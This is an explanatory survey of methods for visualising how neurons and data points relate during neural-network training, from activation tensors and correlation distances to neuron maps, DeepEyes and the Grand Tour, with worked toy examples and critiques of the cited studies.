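# Visualising how neurons relate to each other and to data points during neural-network training

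## What is being compared when neurons and data points are visualised?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small computing elements called neurons, or units. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function to produce a single number, its activation. Many networks use the rectified linear function, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the pixel values of an image. Each later layer works on the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output. For example, a network that recognises handwritten digits outputs ten numbers, one per digit. The layers between the first and last are called hidden layers.

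Training changes the network's weights and biases to reduce its errors on the training data. The standard procedure goes through the data in small batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. An epoch is one complete pass through the data, and a checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. Most people follow training by plotting the error or the accuracy after each epoch. These curves are useful, but Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) note in their survey of the field, *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, that a few summary numbers hide much of what is interesting about a network.

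The alternative is to look inside the network. You record how every neuron responds to a fixed set of examples at many checkpoints, and then draw the neurons or the examples as points, with similar ones close together. The meaning of the drawing depends on how its maker defined similarity.

### The activation tensor

The visualisations start from a three-way table of activations. Researchers save a network with *m* neurons at *n* checkpoints and run the same *p* examples, called the probe set, through each one. An example is one data point, such as an image or, for a language model, a token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. The table therefore contains *n* × *m* × *p* activations, one for each combination of checkpoint, neuron and example. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) calls this table the network's time trace. "Activation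 tensor" is a more descriptive name, since a tensor here is a table that can have more than two dimensions.

These tables get large quickly. *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, 2017) uses a fixed random sample of 2,000 test images for each dataset. Some of its networks have hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, so the table for one such layer at one checkpoint contains two million numbers.

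At a fixed checkpoint, the tensor is a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each example. Each row is a neuron's response profile, which lists its responses across the whole probe set. Each column lists all the neurons' responses to one example, which together are the network's internal representation of that example. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) start from the row, defining a neuron's representation as its responses over a finite dataset. They do this because a complete description would require a lookup table of the neuron's output for every possible input, which nobody can build. They warn against confusing this with the more familiar representation of a single input by a whole layer.

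Each entry in the table records how strongly one neuron (the row) responds to one example (the column). Comparing two rows shows whether two neurons respond alike, and a two- or three-dimensional drawing (a projection) of the rows is a neuron map. Comparing two columns shows whether the network treats two examples alike, and a projection of the columns is an example map. The table's layout can differ in the literature. Hohman and colleagues, for example, describe it with examples as rows and neurons as columns.

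Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply copies of the same neuron to many patches of the image, so a row can be defined in more than one way. Raghu and colleagues give two options for a layer with *c* different neurons copied over a grid of height *h* and width *w*. One can treat each copy as a separate neuron, which gives *hwc* rows of *p* numbers, or join all copies of a neuron into one row, which gives *c* rows of *hwp* numbers. They recommend the second option for comparing a layer with itself at different moments of training. Only the first works for comparing two different layers, because their patches do not correspond. Rauber and colleagues avoid the problem by recording only fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer.

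A neuron's profile covers only the images in the probe set, so two neurons with identical profiles may still behave differently on other images. Gigante and colleagues ask for a representative sample, much smaller than the training data, and mostly used images that the network had not trained on. When they repeated one experiment with training images, the visualisations looked much the same and the main reported correlation changed only from −0.98 to −0.95, so held-out data does not seem to be essential. One checkpoint per epoch was enough for most of their networks, but for networks that switched to a new task every four epochs, they recorded activations every 50 batches to catch changes that recording once per epoch would have blurred.

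### Why activations and not weights

Gigante and colleagues compare neurons by their response profiles rather than their weights, even though training changes the weights. One reason they give is that weight vectors in different layers generally have different lengths, and there is no ordinary distance between vectors of different lengths. In the digit-reading network of Rauber and colleagues, for example, a neuron in the first hidden layer has 784 incoming weights, one per pixel, while a neuron in the second has 1,000. Response profiles have length *p* in every layer.

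The other reason is that weights can carry information that has no bearing on the data. If a corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every image, the weight on that pixel always multiplies zero. Its value never affects the neuron's output, but a comparison of weights would still include it.

A table of activations does not record which neurons feed into which. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models*, treat this as the central weakness of views that draw neurons or examples as points. Diagrams of the wiring show these connections, but simple ones become cluttered with more than a few dozen neurons.

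Raw activations need to be normalised before they are compared. Gigante and colleagues found that the bias, which shifts a neuron's output by a fixed amount, accounted for most of the variation in their tensors. The size of an activation is not very meaningful either, because a larger weight in the next layer can magnify a small difference by any amount. They therefore z-score each neuron at each checkpoint, subtracting its mean activation over the probe set and dividing by its standard deviation. Every profile then has mean 0 and variance 1, so profiles differ only in shape.

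### Four images and three neurons

A toy example shows why it matters what is being compared. The probe set has four images, two of cats and two of dogs. Neurons A and B appear at both an early and a later checkpoint, and neuron C appears only at the later one.

| Neuron | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Dog 1 | Dog 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B, early | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A, later | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
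| B, later | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| C, later | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Pearson's correlation coefficient *r* is the usual measure of whether two profiles rise and fall together. It is the average, over all images, of the product of the two neurons' deviations from their own means, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Early on, A and B both have mean 1.5. A's deviations are (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and B's are (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The products are −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25, which sum to zero, so *r* = 0.

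At the later checkpoint, A's deviations are (1, 1, −1, −1) and B's are (2, 2, −2, −2). Each pair of deviations multiplies to 2, and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, so *r* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1. C's deviations are (−1, −1, 1, 1), the negatives of A's, so *r* = −1 for A and C.

On the raw numbers, the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences) is √20, about 4.47, between the later A and B, and exactly 4 between A and C. A is therefore closer to C, which does the opposite, than to B, which does the same thing twice as strongly. Z-scoring corrects this. A and B both become (1, 1, −1, −1), so the distance between them is 0. C becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1), which differs from A by 2 on each of four images, so the distance between A and C is √16 = 4.

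There is a general rule behind these numbers, which Berthold and Höppner (2016), in *On Clustering Time Series Using Euclidean Distance and Pearson Correlation*, derive in a few lines. The squares of a z-scored profile add up to *p*, because its variance is 1. Expanding the squared distance between two z-scored profiles *a* and *b* therefore gives

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = p + p - 2\sum_{k} a_k b_k = 2p(1-r).$$

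With *p* = 4, this gives a distance of 0 for *r* = 1, √8 (about 2.83) for *r* = 0, and 4 for *r* = −1, the maximum for two z-scored profiles over four images. Measuring Euclidean distance after z-scoring is therefore a way of measuring correlation, even when it isn't described as one. *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (2026) derives a new correlation distance from this identity.

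Rauber and colleagues use correlation differently. Their distance between neurons is 1 − |*r*|, with the sign of the correlation dropped.

| Pair | *r* | Raw Euclidean | Z-scored Euclidean | $1-\lvert r\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, early | 0 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1 |
| A and B, later | 1 | 4.47 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C, later | −1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

During training, A and B move apart under the raw distance but converge under the other two. A and C are as far apart as possible after z-scoring but coincide under 1 − |*r*|.

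Both correlation distances between A and C are valid, but they suit different purposes. Both neurons separate cats from dogs perfectly, and the next layer can turn one into the other with a negative weight, so they belong together in a map that groups neurons carrying the same information. They belong apart in a map that groups neurons by the images on which they are most active, because they share none of those images. A tight cluster in a map built on 1 − |*r*| may well contain neurons that are never strongly active on the same image, and a reader who does not know which distance the map uses can easily conclude the opposite.

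Berthold and Höppner point out that correlation ignores shift and scale, so a neuron whose output barely varies is treated the same as one whose output varies widely if both follow the same pattern. Correlation is also undefined for a neuron with constant output, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which is then zero. This happens in practice when a rectified linear neuron's summed input is negative on every probe image, so it outputs only zeros. Whoever makes the map then has to drop the neuron or invent a rule for it.

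Averaging z-scored series also needs care. The early A and B, z-scored, are (−1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). Their average, (0, 1, −1, 0), has variance 0.5 rather than 1, so the identity no longer holds for it. This matters for k-means, a popular grouping method that assigns each point to the nearest group average. Berthold and Höppner built an artificial test with one noisy group, one cleaner group, and ten extra series that belonged equally to both. Ordinary k-means put nine of the ten in the noisy group, but rescaling the averages split them evenly. On sixteen real datasets, however, the correction changed the groups no more than a different random start did, so in practice the risk looks small.

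### The same table read by columns

Each column describes an image, with A and B as its two coordinates. Early in training, the cats are at (1, 2) and (2, 2) and the dogs are at (1, 1) and (2, 1). These points form a square, so the first cat is as far from the other cat as from the first dog. Later, the change that makes the two rows alike also groups the columns by class, with both cats at (3, 6) and both dogs 4.47 away at (1, 2).

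The rows determine the columns completely, but the distances between columns do not determine the rows. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) make this point about brains in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*. The neurons' tuning (how each neuron's response depends on the stimulus) determines the representational geometry (the distances between the response patterns for different stimuli). Yet quite different sets of neurons can produce the same geometry, because rotating all the patterns together leaves every distance unchanged.

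Suppose two other neurons replaced the later A and B in the toy network, one responding (6.71, 6.71, 2.24, 2.24) to the four images and the other silent on all of them. The example map would be identical, because the cats would still coincide, as would the dogs, and the gap between the two groups would still be 4.47. The neuron map would change from two neurons in perfect agreement to one neuron and a row of zeros for which *r* is undefined. An example map alone is therefore poor evidence about what individual neurons do.

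A single neuron may not be the right thing to put on a map. Raghu and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and looked for directions that the two networks shared. Each direction is a weighted mixture of neurons. In a layer of 512 neurons, keeping only 25 of these directions gave nearly the full accuracy. Keeping the 100 neurons most important to the best 20 directions gave lower accuracy than keeping those 20 directions themselves. Much of what the layer had learned was evidently spread over groups of neurons. A neuron map can still show such a group if its neurons respond alike, but it has no single point for a direction made of many dissimilar neurons.

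### From a table of distances to a drawing

A profile over 2,000 images is a point in 2,000 dimensions, so every method of plotting it on a two-dimensional page loses some information. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main methods.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most and plots the points along the first two or three. This preserves as much variance as any linear view can, but the discarded part may be nearly all of it. In a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs, the first two directions accounted for less than 7% of the variance, compared with about half in a set of mouse brain cells.

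Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places points so that all the distances in the drawing, large and small, match the original ones as closely as possible. It loses fine detail about which points are close neighbours, and it works poorly when the original distances are all nearly equal, as they often are in high dimensions.

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, keeps each point's nearest neighbours near it and pushes other points away. The price is the large distances, so the position of one cluster relative to another may mean little.

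UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) works on the same principle but pulls neighbours together more strongly, producing tighter and more distinct clusters. It too distorts large distances, and it can exaggerate the separation between groups that blend gradually into each other.

When de Bodt and colleagues scored six methods on four datasets, t-SNE preserved local structure best, while PCA and MDS best preserved the overall layout. The six included PHATE, a method for continuous change that Gigante and colleagues adapted to training runs. Rauber and colleagues had earlier chosen between t-SNE and MDS on a similar basis. They used t-SNE for examples because they were interested in neighbourhoods and clusters, and MDS for neurons because they wanted to preserve all the pairwise distances as well as possible.

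MDS also accepts any table of distances, including 1 − |*r*|. With that distance, it places the three later neurons, A, B and C, at a single point. If we use the z-scored Euclidean distance instead, it places A and B at one point and C at another, 4 units away. Projection methods can introduce false patterns, but both of these plots reproduce their distances exactly, so they differ only because of the choice of distance.

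## How are neurons mapped against each other and against examples at one point in training?

The earliest pictures of neurons showed their weights. In a Hinton diagram, each weight is a square, white if positive and black if negative, with an area proportional to the weight's magnitude. Each neuron has its own block of squares, so you can see which inputs push its output up or down, and neurons with similar weights have similar blocks. SNNS's *Weight Display*, a window in an early network simulator, let researchers watch the squares change during learning. The diagram doesn't show the wiring between neurons, and *Preliminary Research*, a set of project notes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, adds that people judge areas less accurately than lengths.

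Hinton diagrams are also poor at showing change over time. Wejchert and Tesauro, in *Neural Network Visualization*, therefore turned each neuron's incoming weights into a single moving point. Every input has a spoke, which is a fixed direction in the plane, and the neuron sits at

$$\sum_k w_k u_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight from input *k* and $u_k$ is an arrow of length 1 along that input's spoke. They tried this on a network with six inputs and two hidden neurons that had to recognise whether a row of six binary digits was symmetrical. When training succeeded, the paths of the two neurons either matched or ran in opposite directions. When it failed, usually one neuron followed a normal path and the other went off on a completely different one early on, because its weights had the wrong signs and the training algorithm could not correct them. So this was already a picture of how neurons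 relate to each other during training, though a very lossy one. If the six spokes are evenly spaced, for example, six equal weights cancel out and put the neuron at the centre, whatever their size.

### Dividing lines among the data points

Unlike either of those drawings, hyperplane diagrams show data points. They date from the same early period, which Craven and Shavlik surveyed in *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1992). For a neuron with two inputs, *x* and *y*, the weighted sum is zero along the line $w_1x + w_2y + b = 0$, positive on one side and negative on the other, so a rectified linear neuron switches on at this line. With three inputs the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane.

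In *Case studies in the use of a hyperplane animator*, Pratt and Nicodemus (1994) animated these lines as two-input networks learned. They credit the animations with revealing several new principles of learning dynamics. These principles led to new algorithms for pruning networks, transfer between networks, and training with positive examples only.

In *GINN*, Darlow and Storkey (2018) built a similar tool for modern networks. They wrote, incorrectly, that early researchers had not tracked such boundaries through learning; the hyperplane animator had done so. Their network takes the coordinates of a pixel and predicts whether it is black or white in a picture of a bottle. It has three hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Because an example is a position in the picture, the screen shows every possible example at once, and each neuron appears as the line where it switches on or off. The first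 layer's lines are straight, but those of later layers can bend wherever they cross a line from an earlier layer, because the later neuron's inputs change differently on the two sides.

Early in training, the first layer's lines mostly slid sideways, and they started to tilt only later. Changing a neuron's bias slides its line without turning it, while changing its weights generally tilts it, so Darlow and Storkey conclude that biases change before weights. They saw the same pattern in deeper layers, and apparently more than once in a run. Their inference is reasonable but not certain, because a change in weights can also slide a line. The line's distance from the origin is $|b|/\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$, so doubling both weights halves that distance without tilting the line. Plotting the biases and weights themselves would show which changed first.

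Some neurons ended up with nearly the same line as another neuron, even though their lines started in different positions. Darlow and Storkey call these neurons copycats and regard them as inefficient. But a line does not show on which side its neuron is active, or how strongly, so two neurons with the same line can still have very different response profiles.

Darlow and Storkey also found an "indecisive" neuron whose line kept flipping between two positions near the end of training, when the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights) was close to zero. The flips did not change the network's error, so a dramatic movement in the animation can be irrelevant to what the network does. All of these findings come from four training runs, one of which failed to reproduce a diamond in the middle of the bottle for reasons they could not determine.

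A drawing like this needs two-dimensional inputs. For inputs with more dimensions, researchers instead measure how the boundaries are distributed. The boundaries cut the input space into regions, and the network is linear within each one. According to *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026), Humayun and colleagues found that late in training these regions move away from the data points and towards the decision boundary, where the network's prediction switches from one class to another.

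*NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) is a browser tool that draws a small network as a wiring diagram. Green pulses show activations moving forward, red pulses show error signals moving back, and the weights change only once the error signal has reached the neuron. In a study with 31 graduate students, NeuroViz scored 80.97 out of 100 for usability, compared with 77.82 for TensorFlow Playground, a well-known Google tool for experimenting with small networks, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students rated each tool after five to seven minutes of use, and the study did not test whether they understood training better afterwards. NeuroViz handles only simple networks in which signals run one way from input to output. It arranges neurons by layer, so it does not show which of them behave alike.

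### Building a neuron map

An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. The boundary of a neuron that takes these pixels as input is a surface in 784 dimensions, which nobody can draw. Rauber and colleagues instead map neurons by their response profiles, and believed they were the first to visualise neurons this way.

Their MNIST example uses the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer of a convolutional network. They compute the distance 1 − |*r*| between each pair of neurons from the activations on 2,000 test images, then place the neurons with MDS.

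The result is a cloud with a few vague clumps. Rauber and colleagues then use the images' class labels for the first time, colouring each neuron by how well it separates one class, such as the 8s, from all the others.

The scores come from a method called extremely randomised trees. A decision tree sorts the images with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether neuron 17's activation is above 0.4. To build an extremely randomised tree, the algorithm generates several random questions at each step, with random thresholds, and keeps the best one. A neuron scores highly if questions about it contribute a lot, across many trees, to separating the 8s from the other digits.

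One common measure of separation is the Gini impurity, 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of 8s in a group of images. It is zero if the group contains only 8s or no 8s. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 images are 8s, which gives an impurity of 0.18. A question about a useful neuron might put 180 of the 8s and 20 other digits on one side. This would lower the average impurity of the two sides, weighted by their sizes, to about 0.04. A question about a useless neuron might also split off 200 images, but only about 20 of them would be 8s, and the impurity would stay at about 0.18.

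The neurons that best distinguish the digit 8 from other digits are scattered across the map before training and next to each other afterwards. Rauber and colleagues report the same change for the other digits and conclude that training creates sets of highly related neurons that work together in the classification task.

They preferred MDS to t-SNE partly because, in preliminary experiments, it gave a more coherent picture of the neurons that discriminate a particular class. That choice favours the pattern they went on to report, but it cannot explain the difference between the two maps, since they used MDS for both.

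We can also expect the neurons to end up together for a statistical reason. If each image is labelled 1 when it is an 8 and 0 otherwise, two neurons that each have a correlation of ρ with the label must have a correlation of at least 2ρ² − 1 with each other. For ρ = 0.9 this is 0.62, so the distance between them is at most 0.38. Two neurons that both track the 8s closely therefore cannot be far apart on an accurate map. For ρ = 0.5 the bound is −0.5, which allows a correlation of zero, so the neurons can be the maximum distance apart. Before training, even the highest-scoring neurons may correlate only weakly with the label, so they need not be close together.

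I think the MNIST result is good evidence that individual neurons come to respond to individual digits, but much weaker evidence that these neurons work together. Two neurons can be close on the map because each detects 8s independently.

### Colouring the map by every class

Rauber and colleagues show all ten digits at once in what they call a discriminative neuron map. Each neuron has the colour of its highest-scoring class, and a higher score gives a stronger colour. They apply the map to a network trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers that is harder than MNIST. In the network's last hidden layer, neurons of the same colour form compact groups that divide up almost the whole layer.

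Rauber and colleagues warn that a strongly coloured neuron may still discriminate weakly in absolute terms. They normalise the scores within each class, so a score measures how good a neuron is relative to the other neurons. The best neuron for picking out 7s therefore gets a strong colour even if no neuron does it well.

Normalising can change which colour a neuron gets. Here are made-up scores for two neurons, where each normalised score is the raw score divided by the highest raw score for that digit.

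| Neuron | Raw score, digit 3 | Raw score, digit 7 | Normalised, digit 3 | Normalised, digit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Q | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Neuron Q gets the colour of digit 7 at full strength, although its raw score for digit 3 is five times higher.

If two neurons carry the same information, some trees use one and some use the other, so the credit is split between them. A neuron with many near-copies can therefore look paler than an equally informative neuron with none.

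### From a neuron to its examples

A neuron's colour on the neuron map shows only a class. To see which images within that class the neuron responds to, Rauber and colleagues colour every image on the example map by the neuron's activation.

The neuron map associates neuron 460 strongly with the digit 3. The SVHN example map has two clusters for each digit, one for dark digits on light backgrounds and one for light digits on dark backgrounds. Neuron 460 activates strongly for only the cluster of 3s on light backgrounds. It also activates strongly for an image in another cluster, a 5 that looks rather like a 3 and is also on a light background.

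"Digit 3" is too broad a description of this neuron, because the neuron mostly doesn't respond to 3s on dark backgrounds, and too narrow, because a 5 of the right shape can activate it. The neuron map alone shows neither fact. The match with the cluster is unlikely to be circular, because neuron 460 is only one of the 512 neurons that help determine where the images sit on the example map. The example cannot show how typical neuron 460 is, since Rauber and colleagues picked it for illustration.

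### DeepEyes: maps for a network that is still training

Training a large network can take days or weeks, so designers would like to spot a bad design before training ends. *DeepEyes* (Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, 2018) is a system that draws its maps during training. Its developers objected that the earlier neuron map requires analysing the complete dataset and does not work for convolutional layers.

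Pezzotti and colleagues treat all the copies of a convolutional neuron as one filter, and use the image patches that the copies receive as examples. As each training batch passes through the network, the system samples patches that together cover at least half of each image. It records every filter's activation on these patches in a table with a row for each filter and a column for each patch. In a fully connected layer, a filter is a single neuron and a patch is a whole image.

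There is little point in studying filters that are about to change, so DeepEyes first helps the user find layers that have stabilised. For each patch, it divides the filters' activations by their sum to get shares $p_1, \dots, p_m$, and computes the perplexity of these shares:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

A patch's perplexity is roughly the number of filters that respond to it. With four filters, activations of (8, 0, 0, 0) have a perplexity of 1, (4, 4, 0, 0) a perplexity of 2, and (2, 2, 2, 2) a perplexity of 4. A histogram shows the values for all the sampled patches, and a second histogram shows which bars are growing or shrinking. A shift towards low values means the filters are becoming more selective. Pezzotti and colleagues consider the layer stable once the bars stop changing.

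They demonstrate this on a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers. After 10 training iterations of one batch each, perplexity was falling in the first layer and rising in the second. They interpret the rise as a response to the changes in the first layer. By 300 iterations, the first layer was stable and the second was changing only slightly.

The histogram can stay steady even when the filters change, because if two filters exchanged roles, the perplexity of every patch would stay the same. Perplexity also ignores the strength of the response, so four activations of 0.01 give the same value as four activations of 2. It is a quick way to decide where to look, but it does not replace closer inspection.

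The next display, the activation heatmap, has one cell per filter. Each cell's colour represents either the filter's highest activation so far or how often the filter responds strongly, which by default means above half of the highest activation in the layer. The heatmap shows "dead" filters, which never respond, and filters that respond to everything. Neither kind helps the next layer distinguish patches. In the first layer of the MNIST network, after 100 iterations, ten of the twenty filters had very low activations and several others responded strongly to every input.

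### The input map and the filter map

The input map is an example map of patches, positioned by the activations entering a layer, whereas Rauber and colleagues use the layer's own activations. Users can colour the map by one filter's activation to see how that filter responds to the different kinds of input the layer receives. They can also show each patch's highest activation across all the layer's filters, which reveals patches that no filter detects. In the MNIST network, these patches were empty background, so missing them did not matter.

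The filter map is DeepEyes's version of the neuron map. It replaces correlation with the weighted Jaccard similarity. For filters *i* and *j*, with activations $a_{ik}$ and $a_{jk}$ on patch *k*, this is

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k \min(a_{ik}, a_{jk})}{\sum_k \max(a_{ik}, a_{jk})}.$$

The similarity between two filters equals 1 if their activations are identical and 0 if they never respond to the same patch. DeepEyes can update both sums after every batch and uses t-SNE to place similar filters close together.

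The three neurons from the toy example, with later profiles A = (3, 3, 1, 1), B = (6, 6, 2, 2) and C = (1, 1, 3, 3), show how much the change of measure matters.

| Pair | $1-\lvert r\rvert$ (0 = same) | Weighted Jaccard (1 = same) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 8/16 = 0.5 |
| A and C | 0 | 4/12 ≈ 0.33 |
| B and C | 0 | 6/18 ≈ 0.33 |

Unlike 1 − |*r*|, the Jaccard similarity separates C from the others. But it rates A and B as only half alike, even though B is A multiplied by two and adds no information. A tool that uses it to find superfluous filters can therefore miss duplicates that differ only in scale.

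The filter map also uses colour differently, giving each filter the colour of the class that produces the most total activation. A filter's point is larger if its activation is concentrated on few classes. A neuron that responds equally to every digit except 8 would distinguish 8s very well from other digits, so the tree method would give it a high score for 8. On the filter map, it would appear as a small point in the colour of another digit.

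### Design changes based on the maps

Pezzotti and colleagues used DeepEyes on three networks. Their MNIST network is a standard example from the Caffe library, with convolutional layers of 20 and 50 filters followed by fully connected layers of 500 and 10 neurons. The heatmap had already suggested that the first layer was too large. In the layer of 500 neurons, the filter map showed groups of neurons for most digits but no visible group for the 5s, and a neuron associated with 5s also responded strongly to 3s. They concluded that the network still needed its final layer to tell the digits apart. But the 500-neuron layer contained dead and duplicate neurons, so they reduced it to 100. They also cut the first layer from 20 filters to 10. Both designs reached 98.2% accuracy after 2,000 iterations.

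The unchanged accuracy shows that the network could do without the neurons Pezzotti and colleagues removed. It is weaker evidence that the maps were needed to find this out, because MNIST is an easy dataset and they do not compare their cuts with equally large cuts made without the maps.

Their second network was AlexNet, a much larger image classifier. In an example included with Caffe, AlexNet first learns to recognise 1,000 kinds of object and is then retrained to recognise 20 styles of picture, such as "Romantic" and "Vintage". DeepEyes showed that the first layer's colour and edge detectors were still useful for the new task. In the fifth layer, a growing number of patches activated no filter. Many came from pictures labelled "Geometric Composition", whose large areas of uniform colour did not appear in the original training images. The same layer had a filter that detected human faces,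 which helps little here because faces appear in pictures of many styles. These observations suggest which layers to retrain, but Pezzotti and colleagues did not test whether a new design would change accuracy.

The third case is the most persuasive. Veta and colleagues had built a network to detect dividing cells in images of tumour tissue. It had four convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 100 neurons and a final layer of two. On the input map of the 100-neuron layer, the dividing cells were already separate from the rest. This map shows what enters the layer, so the convolutional layers must have done most of the separating. Pezzotti and colleagues removed the 100-neuron layer, connected the final layer directly to the last convolutional layer and retrained the network. Test accuracy stayed at 95.9%, and the smaller network was much faster. When they told Veta and colleagues,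 they learned that the network's designers had already reached the same conclusion after several blind modifications.

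## How are individual examples followed as the network learns?

The input map in DeepEyes shows where examples lie at one moment. To see what training does to them, you need maps of the same examples from different moments and a way to compare them. Rauber and colleagues compare maps using the neighbourhood hit, which is the share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the map that belong to its own class, averaged over all 2,000 images. A map with ten equally common classes scattered at random would score about 10%.

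| Test images and layer | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|
| MNIST, raw pixels | 89.12% |
| MNIST, fully connected network, last hidden layer, untrained | 83.78% |
| The same layer after training | 98.36% |
| SVHN, fully connected network, last hidden layer, untrained | 20.94% |
| The same layer after training | 67% |
| SVHN, convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 85.02% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network, last hidden layer, trained | 53.43% |

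The untrained MNIST network groups the digits surprisingly well, though slightly less well than the raw pixels do. Its weights are random and t-SNE never receives the labels, so the grouping must come from the images. Pictures of the same digit have many pixels in common, and random weights mostly keep similar inputs similar. Cantareira, Paulovich and Etemad (2020), in *Visualizing Learning Space in Neural Network Hidden Layers*, also found early separation and explained it the same way.

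Tidy clusters are evidence of learning only when compared with the map from before training. Training reduced the share of wrong-class neighbours from about 16% to under 2% on MNIST, and from 79% to 33% on SVHN, where the untrained map was close to random.

The neighbourhood hit can be much lower than the network's accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network classified 78.7% of the mapped images correctly, although only 53.43% of neighbours shared a class. Its output layer uses all 512 activations, while the map has only two dimensions. Rauber and colleagues therefore take clear separation as a sign that the task is easy for the network, but do not take poor separation as proof that it is hard.

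They also suggest comparing maps of training and test images to spot overfitting, where a network fits its training data in ways that do not carry over to new data. On SVHN, the neighbourhood hit was higher for training images than for test images, by 4.4 points in the fully connected network and 8.8 points in the convolutional one. Yet the convolutional network was far more accurate on test images (93.76% against 77.38%), so the size of the gap is a poor guide on its own.

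The convolutional network misclassified only two of the 2,000 SVHN training images on the map, and one of them had the wrong label. The map also showed two 7s that the network classified correctly but that lay among the 1s, which they resembled. A list of errors would have included the mislabelled image but not these 7s. Rauber and colleagues suspect that the output layer had learned to compensate for a poor representation of these two images, and might fail on similar ones.

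### Two clusters for every digit

Each SVHN digit split into two clusters, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light digits on dark backgrounds, most clearly in the convolutional network. Rauber and colleagues found this difference by selecting points and looking at the corresponding images. They knew of no earlier report of this pattern, although hundreds of publications had used the dataset.

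A digit is the same digit whether it is darker or lighter than its background, so they guessed that removing this variation would make the task easier. They blurred each image slightly, converted it to greyscale and applied the Sobel operator, a filter that measures how sharply brightness changes around each pixel. A step from dark to light gives the same value as an equal step from light to dark, so dark and light digits both become bright outlines.

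Rauber and colleagues then trained the same network designs on the filtered images. Test accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points (1,030 more correct images) in the fully connected network and by 0.65 points (169 more) in the convolutional network. The double clusters disappeared, and the neighbourhood hit rose by 9.06 and 1.43 points respectively. They say the convolutional network gained less because it had less room to improve and because its layers can already do similar filtering.

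The map led to a useful experiment, but the result does not quite prove that the light and dark versions had been holding the networks back, because the filter also removes colour and gradual shading. Inverting only the light-on-dark images would have been a cleaner test.

### Why maps from different epochs do not line up

Two maps are enough to compare a network before and after training. Following one image through training takes many maps, and t-SNE can make them hard to compare. It does little to preserve large distances, so a small change in the data or a different random start can move a whole cluster to the other side of the map.

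*Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020) shows that making a separate t-SNE or UMAP map for each epoch can suggest large movements that did not happen in the network. The paper's MNIST network started to stabilise around epoch 30, but its maps of epochs 30, 31 and 32 still looked quite different from one another.

Rotating and shifting the finished maps to align them does not solve this, because clusters can change places relative to each other. Rauber and colleagues also tried starting each map from the previous one. This made the sequence smoother but introduced a bias, because each run of t-SNE began from a better arrangement than the last. The maps would therefore appear to improve even if the activations did not.

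One study followed individual images across epochs by putting all their activations into a single t-SNE projection. It used 2,000 MNIST images at six checkpoints from epoch 0 to epoch 100, which gave 12,000 points, and joined each image's six points into a trail. Because 2,000 separate trails would be hard to read, similar ones were bundled together. Colour shows the class, and brighter segments come from later epochs. The early points ended up in the middle and the later ones around the outside, although t-SNE had no information about time.

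*Projection Path Explorer* (Hinterreiter, Steinparz and colleagues, 2020) projects many paths together because they would not otherwise share one space. The drawback is that every epoch affects the position of every other, and adding a checkpoint means recomputing the whole map. Bundling the paths also moves them away from their projected positions. Cantareira and colleagues object that changes confined to the middle of training are hard to see in such a picture.

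A joint t-SNE projection can also produce shapes that are not in the data. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) describes a spiral in the projected training path of a Pythia language model and attributes it mainly to the visualisation. Each point there is a whole model rather than an example, but the method is the same.

### Holding the view still

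The Grand Tour avoids the problem by using only linear projections. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger apply it to a network's final outputs, ten positive numbers $p_1, \dots, p_{10}$ that add up to 1 and give the network's confidence in each class. Each class has a fixed point on the screen, $v_i$, and an example sits at

$$y = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

An example that the network assigns to one class with full confidence sits on that class's point, and one split evenly between two classes sits halfway between their points. If training changes the outputs by $\Delta p_i$, the example moves by $\sum_i \Delta p_i v_i$, so doubling the change doubles the movement. An example whose outputs stay the same does not move, even if other examples do.

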